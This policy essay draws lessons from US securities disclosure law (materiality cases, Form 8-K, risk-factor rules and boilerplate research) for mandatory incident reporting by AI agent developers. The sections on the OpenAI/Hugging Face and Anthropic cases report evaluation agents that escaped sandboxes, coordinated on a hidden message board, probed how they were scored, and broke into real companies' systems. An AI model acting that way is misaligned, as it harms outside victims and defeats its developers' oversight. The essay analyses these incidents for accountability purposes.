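# What Securities Disclosure Rules Teach About Mandatory Safety Disclosure for AI Agents

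## What do securities disclosure rules do, and why look to them for AI agents?

Securities disclosure rules require companies that sell shares or bonds to the public to publish information about their business, finances and risks. In the United States, the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) writes and enforces these rules. Its authority comes from two laws passed after the 1929 stock market crash, the Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Both require companies to disclose "material" information, which roughly means information that a reasonable investor would very likely consider important.

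AI agents are software that acts for people over many steps with little supervision. They raise a similar problem, because developers know how their agents behave and outsiders mostly learn what the developers choose to tell them. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Social Science Research Council, argued that public oversight of AI should start with the SEC's regime, which it called "one of the few proven systems for assessing corporate risk at scale". Whether that regime is proven depends on what disclosure is meant to achieve.

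### Who must file, and what they file

A company takes on a continuing duty to report to the SEC when it sells securities in a registered public offering or lists them on a US exchange. A company that does neither can still come under the duty by growing. According to the SEC's *Exchange Act Reporting and Registration* (2024), a company with more than $10 million in assets must report once a class of its shares has 2,000 holders of record, or 500 who are not "accredited" investors (broadly, people with high incomes or large fortunes). The company may exclude employees who received their shares as pay from that count.

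Companies below these thresholds can stay private. They are still subject to the law against securities fraud, but they file no annual or quarterly reports. Very large companies can stay private for years, which Strauss and colleagues blame on the JOBS Act of 2012. The act raised the general threshold from 500 holders to 2,000, and a special purpose vehicle counts as a single holder even though it pools money from many investors. When Strauss and colleagues wrote in October 2025, both OpenAI and Anthropic were private. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*), after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News (2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*).

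Before going public, a company files a registration statement, often on Form S-1. Its central document is the prospectus, which describes the offering, the securities and the company to prospective buyers, according to the SEC's *Registration Statement*. A second part contains exhibits and other information that the company must file but need not deliver to investors, according to the SEC's *What is a Registration Statement?*.

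After that, the company files an annual report, Form 10-K. Its topics come in a fixed order, which the SEC's *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q* goes through item by item. The company describes its business, then its most significant risks (the "risk factors"), then any important pending lawsuits. Management then gives its own view of the year's results. The financial statements follow, audited by an independent accountant, and later items cover directors and executive pay. The chief executive and the chief financial officer must certify the report. The SEC sets the topics and its staff may question what a company writes, but the agency does not vouch for the accuracy of any filing. The company also files a shorter report, Form 10-Q, after each of the first three quarters of the year.

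Companies use Form 8-K to report news that cannot wait for the next quarterly report. They must file most 8-Ks within four business days of the event, according to the SEC's *How to Read an 8-K*. Events that require a filing include a bankruptcy, a change of auditor, the departure of a director and the signing of a major contract outside the ordinary course of business. Since December 2023, companies must also report cybersecurity incidents under Item 1.05 of the form, but only if they judge them material, whereas a bankruptcy always requires a filing. Companies can voluntarily report anything else they believe is important under Item 8.01.

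The SEC is revising parts of this system. In January 2026 it asked for comments on Regulation S-K, which governs everything in these filings except the financial statements. In May, its *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) proposed simpler filer categories and longer deadlines for the smallest filers.

### Agents, autonomy and permissions

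An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps, with limited human involvement. Suppose someone gives an agent access to their email and a payment card, and asks it to keep the household supplied and pay the bills. The agent reads a message from the electricity company, opens the company's website, checks the amount and pays.

*Autonomy* is how much the agent does without a person approving or directing each step. An agent that pays bills while its owner sleeps has more autonomy than one that prepares each payment and waits for approval. *Permissions* are the accounts, tools, networks, data and money that the agent can use, and the actions it may take with them. For example, an owner might let the agent read mail but not delete it, and spend up to $200 a month. Autonomy and permissions vary independently. An unsupervised agent that can only read might misunderstand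 a bill, but it cannot pay it. If an agent has full access to a bank account but asks before every transfer, its safety depends on how carefully the owner checks each request, and the owner may be paying less attention by the fortieth.

An *agent incident* is an event in which an agent's actions caused harm or went beyond what it was authorized to do. Paying a fraudulent invoice would qualify because of the harm. Opening a store credit account to get a discount would qualify even if it saved money, because the owner never agreed to it. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as when the bank blocks the fraudulent payment. Responsibility may be split between the *developer*, which builds the agent or its underlying model, and the *deployer*, which puts it to use. In the two cases that follow, the developers were testing their own models.

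### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models can find and exploit weaknesses in software, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, inside sealed-off virtual computers. Instead they found ways to communicate and to reach the internet, and between July 11 and July 13 they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by staff of the evaluation organization METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, reports that roughly 1,200 agents were on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, credentials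 and limited internal data.

Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack before OpenAI, whose agents had carried it out. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, reported it to law enforcement and published an account on July 16. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system but could not identify the model behind it. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) listed among the main findings that OpenAI did not yet know the agents were its own. After an internal security alert on July 19, OpenAI investigated and on July 20 found credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced after the break-in. OpenAI informed Hugging Face that day and the public on July 21.

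People at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem much earlier. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an evaluation whose agents were using an improvised message board. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand the agents' messages, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7. If a rule's deadline ran from the date a company "becomes aware" of an incident, someone would have to decide which of these dates counted.

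OpenAI largely decided what information came out afterwards, and when. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) noted that three days after OpenAI's announcement, neither company had given the exact date of the attack. OpenAI added updates on July 28 and 29, gave a conference presentation on August 5, and published its technical report on August 26, the same day as METR's. It had invited in METR and Redwood and gave them more than a thousand full transcripts, but it also set the period they could examine, excluded its own investigation process from their scope, and kept the right to redact non-public information. METR took no payment except free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments. It stated that, apart from the redactions noted in the report, OpenAI had made none that were important to METR's conclusions.

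### Anthropic's four incidents

On July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began to review 141,006 past evaluation runs for signs that its Claude models had reached the internet from tests without intended internet access. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day and by July 24 had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. It notified the affected organizations on July 27 and disclosed the incidents publicly on July 30. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the two organizations the company had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

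All three arose from exercises in which Claude had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional company's computers. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access, so its actual permissions differed from the stated ones. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

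That first search missed a set of transcripts that Anthropic found in August while gathering material for METR. They showed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026. Anthropic disclosed it on September 9, as Infosecurity Magazine reported, about eight months after it happened. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe. The four incidents do not include one that the UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4 from its own testing of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) treats that incident separately.

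In September Anthropic also withdrew part of its July assessment. In July it had judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (a model's disposition to act as its developers intend). After closer study, it concluded that its models had discounted considerable evidence that they were on the real internet and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. By then it had signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation. Like OpenAI, it had published its findings on its own website and on its own timetable. Its shares did not begin trading on Nasdaq until ten weeks later.

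### Informing, disciplining and learning

Disclosure may serve to inform readers, to change the behavior of the company that discloses, or to help others learn from its failures. Strauss and colleagues combine the first two purposes in one mechanism. Auditors, insurers and researchers use the published facts, and investors then reward well-run companies with cheaper capital and punish careless ones. This works only if the company reports something specific, a reader notices and understands it, that reader acts on it, and the company cares about the reaction. A rule that produces accurate filings can still fail at any of the later steps.

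In *Optimizing the U.S. Public Company Disclosure Framework* (2026), the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation argued that Regulation S-K, whose specific requirements now run to 300 pages, produces so much unimportant detail that investors have trouble finding what they can use. Corporations are among the committee's contributors, and it wants lighter duties for companies, so it can be expected to stress the drawbacks of disclosure. It still defends standardized topics and quarterly updates because they let investors compare companies.

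Disclosure rules can change a company's behavior even if nobody reads the filing. An executive who must certify a report has a reason to find out whether it is true, and a company that must report incidents needs some way to detect them. But the rules can also discourage detection. Anthropic discovered its incidents because it went looking, and a company that expects a penalty for each incident it finds has a reason to look less hard.

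Other developers need different facts from the ones investors need. OpenAI's statement that the July events did not affect customer data or product availability is clearly useful to shareholders, but a rival laboratory can learn almost nothing from it. The news that agents had escaped a test environment and entered another company's systems prompted Anthropic's review. This is the clearest example of learning in either case. The evidence for it is Anthropic's own explanation, though the two-day gap makes that easy to believe.

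Fast disclosure serves some of these purposes but hurts others. On July 21, OpenAI said the agents had broken in to obtain test solutions. Five weeks later, METR found that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. A laboratory acting on the July explanation would have locked away its answer files, whereas METR's finding points to unsolvable tasks and to what agents believe about their graders. Anthropic's July account had the same problem, which the company attributed to its wish to disclose quickly. A report due within days can therefore warn the public in time but give other developers the wrong cause.

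Finding the cause of an incident takes cooperation from the company under investigation, and publicity can discourage it. METR wants companies to log agent incidents systematically and open the worst ones to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. But in its report on an investigation that OpenAI had requested, METR acknowledged that it had weighed the risk of making developers less willing to invite outside investigators while it drafted the report and negotiated redactions. METR stood by its conclusions, but the concern had affected some of its judgment calls.

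## How does the materiality test decide what must be disclosed?

Much of what a listed company reports depends on which facts its executives and lawyers first judge to be material. The securities statutes use the word "material" without defining it. The Supreme Court defined it in lawsuits over a takeover, a merger and a cold remedy.

### The cases behind the test

The definition of materiality comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC Industries from TSC's founder and his family, and five of its nominees had joined TSC's board. The board then proposed to sell all of TSC's assets to National. Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued over the document used to seek shareholders' approval of the deal. The document did not mention that National's president now chaired TSC's board. It also included an investment bank's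 favorable opinion but left out unfavorable information the bank provided later.

The appeals court ruled for Northway, treating as material any fact that a reasonable shareholder *might* consider important. The Supreme Court thought this standard was too broad and required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the fact important in deciding how to vote. Northway had to show that the fact would have been significant to a reasonable shareholder's decision, but not that it would have changed anyone's vote.

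The same opinion also defines a fact as material if a reasonable investor would very likely have thought that it significantly altered the "total mix" of available information, a wording quoted in the SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999). News that merely repeats what investors already know therefore fails the test. The Court kept the bar high because managers afraid of lawsuits would otherwise "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information", a concern Justice Sotomayor recalled 35 years later in a passage quoted by HBW Insight (2011). Similarly, an AI developer could publish every command that its safeguards blocked last year without helping readers judge whether its agents are safe.

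*Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988) extended the test from voting to the buying and selling of shares. It also addressed events that may never happen, such as a proposed merger. Basic had discussed merging with Combustion Engineering since 1976 and publicly denied the talks three times. In December 1978 its board accepted an offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold for about $20 to $30 a share after the first denial sued.

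Basic argued that merger talks become material only once the two sides have agreed on price and structure. The Court conceded that such a rule is easier to follow, but held that treating any single fact as decisive will cover too much or too little. It also rejected the idea that tentative news would mislead the public, quoting an appeals court's remark that this "assumes that investors are nitwits". It adopted a formula from a 1968 appeals court decision, which weighs the probability that an uncertain event will happen against its magnitude, "in light of the totality of the company activity". Evidence of probability includes board resolutions and instructions to investment banks, while magnitude can be judged from the size of the two companies and the likely premium over the market price. The Court sent the question of whether Basic's talks had been material back to the lower courts.

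The U.S. Supreme Court's *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011) is the closest of these cases to an agent incident, because the undisclosed facts were scattered reports that a product had hurt people. Matrixx sold Zicam Cold Remedy, which allegedly made up about 70% of its sales. According to the complaint, a neurologist called the company's customer service line in 1999 to report patients who had lost their sense of smell. By September 2003, a doctor at the University of Colorado had seen ten such patients. When he prepared to present the findings, Matrixx told him he could not use its name or its products' names. A month later, the company said Zicam was "poised for growth". On January 30, 2004, a news agency reported that the Food and Drug Administration was looking into complaints, and the shares fell from $13.55 to $11.97.

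Matrixx argued that the reports could not matter to investors because there were too few of them to be statistically significant. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed and let the suit proceed, as the Congressional Research Service's *Duty to Disclose to Shareholders* explains. Doctors and regulators act on evidence that is not statistically significant, so investors may reasonably care about it too. But the Court required something more than the existence of a report, which can come from the report's source, content or context. Reichertz's *A MATRIXX Revolution, Part II* quotes the Court's observation that the regulator received nearly 500,000 adverse event reports in 2009. Developers of AI agents also receive many reports of odd behavior, most of them trivial, and often cannot tell at first which ones point to a serious defect.

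Accountants commonly treated an error of less than 5% in a financial statement as immaterial unless it involved something egregious, such as theft by senior managers. In its 1999 bulletin, the SEC staff accepted this rule of thumb as an initial step, but wrote that relying on it exclusively "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". A smaller error can be material if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a failure to meet analysts' expectations, affects compliance with regulations or loan agreements, raises managers' pay or conceals an unlawful transaction. It can also be material if it concerns a small part of the business that management has presented as important to future profits.

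The bulletin gives the staff's interpretation and does not bind companies as a rule would. *No need to change SEC guidance on materiality* (Thomson Reuters, 2024) reports that experts thought it had held up well on its 25th anniversary. It covers only errors in financial statements, and a footnote expressly leaves aside whether events can be material to investors for non-financial reasons. Applying its list to an agent that broke into a computer system is therefore an argument by analogy.

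### Material facts that a company may keep to itself

A fact can be material without any law requiring the company to publish it. The main antifraud rule, Rule 10b-5, prohibits false statements about material facts and half-truths that mislead by omitting such facts. It does not prohibit silence alone. The Court said this in a footnote in *Basic* and repeated it in *Matrixx*. It added that companies can control what they must disclose under the rule "by controlling what they say to the market", as quoted in Mondaq's *In Matrixx Initiatives Inc v Siracusano the United States Supreme Court Reaffirms*.

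The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), holding unanimously that investors cannot sue under Rule 10b-5(b) just because a company omitted information that SEC rules required it to disclose. They must identify a statement that the omission made misleading. A Macquarie subsidiary stored heavy fuel oil containing about 3% sulfur. In 2016 the UN's shipping agency adopted a 0.5% cap that would apply from 2020, but Macquarie did not discuss it in its public offering documents. In 2018 Macquarie announced that customers were renting less storage, and its shares fell 41%. Investors sued, citing SEC rules that require companies to disclose known trends likely to have a material effect on revenue. The SEC can still punish such omissions, and the 1933 Act separately makes companies liable for leaving required facts out of a registration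 statement.

Langevoort (2025) thinks the Court went wrong in *Basic*. He calls the footnote "pure dicta", meaning remarks unnecessary to the decision. In his view, the Court borrowed the principle from an insider trading case, *Chiarella v. United States*, even though anonymous trading raises quite different problems from corporate disclosure. His criticism of how the doctrine arose is fair, but after *Macquarie* it is unlikely to change the law soon.

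A disclosure rule for AI agents would therefore need both a threshold and a duty to report whatever crosses it. Without the duty, a listed developer could conclude that an agent incident was material and still say nothing. It would have to disclose the incident only if the information was required in a filing, or if leaving it out would make one of the developer's own statements misleading. A developer that had said its test environments were secure would therefore have more to correct than one that had never made that claim.

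### What the investor's share leaves out

A simple calculation can illustrate how the probability and magnitude test treats agent incidents, although courts weigh the two factors without multiplying them and no fixed percentage determines materiality. Suppose an incident has a 10% chance of leading to a $500 million liability, which makes its expected cost $50 million. That is about 0.3% of one quarter's revenue for a company with quarterly revenue of $17 billion, and 250% for a company with quarterly revenue of $20 million.

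The result also depends on which figure the cost is compared with. Accountants usually apply the 5% rule to profit, and $50 million could exceed the entire quarterly profit of a large company that barely breaks even. An expected cost also doesn't show how bad the worst case would be. The smaller company has a 10% chance of owing more than six years' revenue, which would probably put it out of business, while the larger one would owe about 3% of a quarter's revenue.

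So far the example has counted only what the company pays. Let *H* be the harm that an incident does to outsiders, in dollars, and let *s* be the share of it that comes back to the company through lawsuits, fines and lost business. The company loses *s* × *H*. Its shareholders own a claim on the company's profits, so this is also all that reaches them. The rest, (1 − *s*) × *H*, falls on people who may not own a single share. If the harm has probability *p* and the company's revenue is *R*, the investor's version of the question is roughly how large this ratio is:

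*p* × *s* × *H* ÷ *R*

The $500 million liability could come from an incident that did $5 billion of harm, with the company bearing a tenth of it (*s* = 10%). If the victims live in many countries, cannot prove which agent harmed them, or signed away their right to sue, *s* might fall to 1%. The company's loss would then fall to $50 million and its expected cost to $5 million, or 0.03% of the larger company's quarterly revenue, even though the victims lost as much as before.

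Because materiality is measured relative to revenue, the largest developers of AI agents may have the least to report. An incident that a start-up would have to disclose can be immaterial to a company hundreds of times its size. Yet the largest developers probably run the most agents, and their models power many of the products that other companies sell. The effect is weaker if harm grows with revenue, as it might when one flaw affects every customer at once. It is strongest for a single incident that costs about the same whatever the developer's size, such as a break-in at one victim.

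Harm to outsiders counts only if it costs the company money, whether through liability, regulation or damage to its reputation. Where all three are weak, a serious incident can be immaterial to investors. The test works better as liability law improves, so it works worst for new kinds of harm, because courts have not yet decided who pays for them.

Near misses are rarely material, because *H* is zero. A near miss can still matter to investors as evidence about future losses. If a blocked attack shows that the yearly chance of a $500 million loss is 2% rather than 1%, the expected cost rises by $5 million a year. That increase might be material for a start-up but too small to matter for a large developer. An engineer at another company would find the event useful whatever its cost, because they want to know how the agent got so far.

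### When a cheap incident is material

The best reply is that this arithmetic leaves out some of what companies lose. *s* can exceed 1, because customers may leave after an incident that hurt few people, and regulators may restrict a product after one that hurt nobody. In *Matrixx*, for example, nine people had sued over Zicam by early February 2004, which would not normally threaten a company. But Zicam allegedly accounted for most of the company's sales, and its shares fell about 12% on a report that the regulator was asking questions.

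The qualitative factors in the staff bulletin support the same conclusion. Many AI developers present agents as the future of their business, so even a small agent failure resembles an error in a segment that management has called important. If an agent breaks into someone else's computers, its developer may also have broken the law. The SEC staff said that a company expecting a strong market reaction should take it into account, but they considered market reaction too blunt a measure to use alone.

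The reply is most convincing for incidents that are already public. Customers cannot lose trust over something they never hear about, so executives who expect an incident to stay secret will be tempted to put its cost at almost nothing. This is a legal mistake, because the test is how a reasonable investor would see the fact if it came out, and under *Basic* a company's wish for secrecy is irrelevant to materiality. But the company makes the first judgment in private, and outsiders may never have a chance to challenge it. For example, the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach in July 2026 had not noticed that its models had broken in.

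OpenAI's case from the same month shows the limits of each argument. Suppose the company had been listed, with revenue of a round $10 billion a quarter. Suppose also that the break-in at Hugging Face cost its victims $20 million and that OpenAI paid all of it, which would be 0.2% of a quarter's revenue. OpenAI's own customers lost no data, and its products kept running. On these facts, a lawyer could have advised on July 20 that the incident was immaterial.

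A lawyer on the other side would start with the fact that OpenAI sells agents. Its agents had escaped a sealed test, coordinated in the hundreds and attacked another company, while OpenAI failed to recognize them as its own. A business deciding whether to give such agents access to its systems would want to know this, and so would a regulator. This seems the better argument. OpenAI's growth depends on customers trusting its agents, so there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have considered the news important. The argument is a little weaker because OpenAI had switched off safeguards for the test, and customers would not have been using the agents in that state.

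The earlier warnings are much harder to call material, because investors had little reason to care about them until it was too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. When OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble in late May and again on June 27, no outsider was known to have been harmed, and a lawyer would probably have classed either warning as a technical problem inside a test. But June 27 was two weeks before the attack began, and disclosure then would have been more useful to Hugging Face than anything OpenAI published afterwards.

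### Impact materiality

The main alternative is *impact materiality*, under which a company must report its important effects on people or the environment, whether or not they affect its finances. The idea has its fullest legal form in the European Union's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022. Its "double materiality" test requires companies to report on a sustainability matter if it is important either financially or for its impact.

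Under the EU's reporting standards, a company judges harm that has already happened by how grave it is, how widely it has spread and how hard it would be to put right. For potential impacts, the company also considers how likely the harm is, though a grave harm to human rights takes priority even if it is unlikely. This test keeps *p* and *H* but drops *s* and *R*. A developer's large size therefore does not make a harm less material, harm to a victim who cannot sue counts as much as harm to one who can, and a near miss counts as a potential impact. OpenAI's May and June warnings would have been more likely to meet this test, provided that someone at the company had understood what they meant.

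The EU has since narrowed these rules. The 2022 directive would eventually have covered most companies with more than 250 employees. In 2025 the EU postponed the start for companies that had not yet begun to report, and in February 2026 it limited the duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and annual turnover above €450 million. It kept double materiality. But the reports are annual, and they cover the environment, workers, communities, consumers and business conduct. Some agent incidents would fit, such as those that affect consumers' privacy, but an agent's attack on another company's servers would fit only awkwardly.

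Impact materiality is also harder to apply than the investor's test. American judges can ask what a reasonable investor would think because investors share an interest in the value of their shares, and courts have worked out the details in fifty years of decisions since *TSC*. The people an AI agent might harm have no such common interest, and there is no comparable body of cases about them. With no company revenue to compare the harm against, it is also unclear how much harm should require disclosure, and trivial disclosures could again bury important ones. A rule for agents that used this test would need an absolute threshold, such as the number of people affected, the kind of system entered or the amount of money lost.

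## Did mandatory risk warnings inform investors or produce boilerplate?

Since 2005, the SEC has required most listed companies to describe their main risks in every annual report, and it has largely let them decide which risks those are. A law requiring AI developers to "describe the risks" of their agents would give them the same freedom. Investors learned something from the warnings, especially specific ones. But the warnings also grew longer and more repetitive, and the SEC's 2020 attempt to shorten them failed.

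### The rules of 2005 and 2020

The SEC had long required companies selling new securities to list "risk factors" in their prospectuses, and in July 2005 it extended the requirement to annual reports. It wanted the section to give investors "a clear and concise summary of the material risks", in plain English. Quarterly reports had to cover only material changes, and the SEC discouraged companies from repeating the rest. Some companies objected that they already discussed risks in other parts of their reports. Many companies had published risk factors voluntarily for years, partly because a warning can protect a company when investors sue over a forecast that turned out wrong.

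Paul Atkins, now the SEC chair, was a commissioner at the time and supported the rule. In *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival and Disclosure* (2026), he recalled that he and his colleagues had expected two or three pages on "what keeps management up at night".

Companies wrote far more than that, and in August 2020 the SEC amended the rule. Companies now had to disclose their "material" risks instead of the "most significant" ones, group them under headings, and put any that could apply to every company at the end, under "General Risk Factors". If the section ran past 15 pages, they also had to add a summary of no more than two pages near the front of the report. The SEC estimated that about 40% of filers exceeded 15 pages. It thought some might cut their text to avoid writing a summary, but only "to the extent that such an incentive outweighs perceived litigation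 risks".

The SEC rejected two stronger measures. It did not require companies to rank their risks, because it wanted to let them choose the order. It also did not require them to explain why a generic risk was material to them, because they already had to explain how each risk affected them and it considered the addition largely redundant.

### Why the summary rule failed

*SEC Risk Factor Disclosure Rules* (Kingsley, Solomon and Jaconi, 2021) compared the annual reports of 439 S&P 500 companies before and after the amendment. The average risk section grew from about 12 pages to about 13, and 79% of the companies added pages. The new summaries and warnings about COVID-19 accounted for some of the growth, but even without the summaries the average rose above 12.5 pages. By the fifth year, the average had reached 14.3 pages, with 32 risk factors per company, according to *Limited Risk Disclosure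 Updates Despite Political and Economic Volatility* (Kingsley and Jaconi, 2026). The sample of companies varied slightly from year to year.

In Atkins's account, some companies may have trimmed their risk factor sections to avoid having to write a summary, but many more kept the long version and added one. The 2021 figures broadly support him, though they also show some success in shortening the sections. Kingsley and colleagues found that 32 companies cut their sections from over 15 pages to 15 or fewer, while roughly 70 were over the limit and wrote the summary. Most of these summaries repeated all or most of the individual risk factor headings, often word for word. Only 21 companies prioritized their risks or listed fewer than half of them.

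A simpler problem, which Atkins doesn't mention, is that most of these large companies' risk sections were already under 15 pages. A company could write five times as much as he had expected in 2005 and still not need a summary.

The amendment that replaced "most significant" with "material" was meant to narrow the section, but the new wording may allow a longer one. "Most significant" implies a short, ranked list, whereas a large company can have dozens of risks that meet the threshold of "material". In practice, companies seem to have ignored the difference. Kingsley, Solomon and Jaconi, in *Largest Companies View AI as a Risk Multiplier*, counted just under 31 risk factors per company before the amendment and 31.5 in its fourth year.

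The headings did not separate general risks from specific ones either. About a third of the companies used the "General Risk Factors" heading and listed around five risks under it. Some put cybersecurity or the loss of key staff there, while others listed the same risks as specific to their business.

### Measuring boilerplate

Researchers have developed measures of the text of risk warnings because page counts cannot show whether a warning is useful. *Boilerplate* is the share of words in phrases that appear in many companies' filings. *Stickiness* is the share of the text that is unchanged from the previous year's filing. *Specificity* is the number of names, places, dates and amounts divided by the total number of words.

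Suppose a frozen-food company relies on a single trucking firm. It could write either of these warnings, each 25 words long:

> We depend on third parties for key services. Any interruption could have a material adverse effect on our business, financial condition and results of operations.

> Northfield Freight carries 80% of our frozen food from Ohio. Its contract ends June 30, 2027, and replacing it could cost $4 million a year.

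This example assumes that the last 15 words of the general version, from "could have" onward, appear in many other filings. Five items in the specific version count toward specificity: a company name, a percentage, a place, a date and an amount of money. If a year later the trucking firm carries 70% of the food and its contract runs to 2029, the company needs to change two words of the specific version and none of the general one.

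| Measure | General version | Specific version |
|---|---|---|
| Boilerplate | 15 of 25 words (60%) | 0 of 25 words (0%) |
| Specificity | 0 items in 25 words (0%) | 5 items in 25 words (20%) |
| Stickiness after a year | 25 of 25 words (100%) | 23 of 25 words (92%) |

The last row shows how crude these measures can be. The specific warning scores 92% for stickiness even though the company updated the most important facts. Comparing whole sentences would give a score of 0%, because both sentences changed. Specificity scores can also mislead. "Our only factory floods most winters" scores zero because it contains no name, date or amount, while a list of office addresses scores very well. These errors matter less when averaging thousands of filings than when judging a single one.

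### What investors learned

Companies that face more risk write more about it. *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (Campbell, Chen, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2014) used keyword lists to measure how much each company wrote about different kinds of risk, such as financial, legal and tax risk, in the first years of the rule, from 2005 to 2008. Companies more exposed to one kind of risk gave it a larger part of the risk factor section. Investors also took the warnings into account when judging how risky a company was and what it was worth. Campbell and colleagues concluded that the SEC had been right to require the section.

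*Textual Risk Disclosures and Investors' Risk Perceptions* (Kravet and Muslu, 2013) counted sentences about risk in entire annual reports filed between 1994 and 2007. When a company added such sentences, its share price became more volatile after the filing, its shares traded more heavily, and analysts' revised forecasts diverged more. The effect was weaker where a company departed from its industry's pattern, which Kravet and Muslu took as partial support for the complaint about boilerplate. Most of the reports predate the 2005 rule, so the findings apply more to risk disclosure in general than to the mandatory section.

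Neither study can fully separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of everything else investors learn at the same time. A company in trouble will probably add warnings to the same report that contains its bad results. Statistical controls reduce this problem but do not remove it.

*The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) measured how specific each company's risk section was, using software that recognizes names, places, dates and amounts. The stock market reacted more strongly to annual reports with more specific sections, and analysts were better able to assess those companies' underlying risk. Companies choose how specific to be, and those that choose detail may also communicate better in other ways. Still, the result is consistent with readers being able to use the warning about Northfield Freight and getting little from the less specific one.

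Meanwhile, annual reports were getting worse by most of these measures. Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure*, found that the median report grew from about 23,000 words in 1996 to nearly 50,000 in 2013. Boilerplate and stickiness rose, and specificity fell. They used software to sort the text into 150 topics and found that three accounted for almost all the growth in length: risk factors, internal controls, and fair value (an accounting method). New requirements led to much of the growth in all three.

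Beatty, Cheng and Zhang (2019), in *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?*, examined warnings that a company might have trouble raising money. Before the 2008 financial crisis, investors reacted when a company disclosed more of this risk than they expected. The reaction weakened during the crisis and afterwards. Beatty and colleagues attribute this to a greater fear of lawsuits, which led companies to warn of unimportant risks. Investors may also have reacted less during the crisis because they already knew that credit was scarce, but this explains the later years less well. The favorable results of Campbell and colleagues come from data that end in 2008, so the risk factor section may have been informative at first and become less so.

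### Information that investors missed

A filing can also contain valuable information that few people notice. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) compared US companies' annual and quarterly reports from 1995 to 2014 with the same companies' reports from a year earlier. Companies that changed their wording a lot tended to have worse news later, including lower profits and more bankruptcies. Buying shares in companies that changed little and betting against those that changed a lot would have earned up to 1.88% a month after adjusting for standard risks, with the highest return coming from changes to the risk factors. Share prices barely moved when the reports came out, so most investors had apparently missed the changes.

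The earlier studies, in which markets did react, mostly measured how much companies wrote about risk, while Cohen and colleagues measured any change in wording. That difference may explain why the findings seem to conflict. Investors may notice three added pages of warnings and miss one altered sentence on page 12. Stickiness also looks less harmful, because if a company copies its text every year, a change is more likely to mean something, and anyone who compares the two versions can find it.

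In the first half of 2025, the new Trump administration raised tariffs and other countries responded with their own, which tested whether companies update their risk warnings when conditions change. Kingsley and Jaconi checked the first quarterly reports that 427 large companies filed after April 2. Only 94 had updated their risk factors, 81 of them to mention trade policy. The other 333 reported no changes. Some may not have been much affected, and others may already have had a warning about "changes in trade policy" that was vague enough to cover the new tariffs.

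In the same count, only 30 of the 427 companies restated their whole risk section that quarter, and all 30 had changed some of it. This qualifies a common complaint, made by the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, that many companies repeat unchanged risk factors every quarter to protect themselves in court. The Committee cited a 2024 text-mining study by Xiaoqian Zhu and colleagues. Among the largest companies, at least, most of the repetition is from one annual report to the next.

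### Why companies list every risk

A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate* (2026) compared risk factors to "a free insurance policy", because investors cannot easily claim that a company hid a risk it had warned them about. Suppose an extra warning costs $1,000 to draft and has a one in a thousand chance of defeating a $10 million lawsuit. Its expected value to the company is $10,000, so the lawyers will add it, and they will make the same calculation for the next one. This calculation does not include the time readers need to find the important warning among 32.

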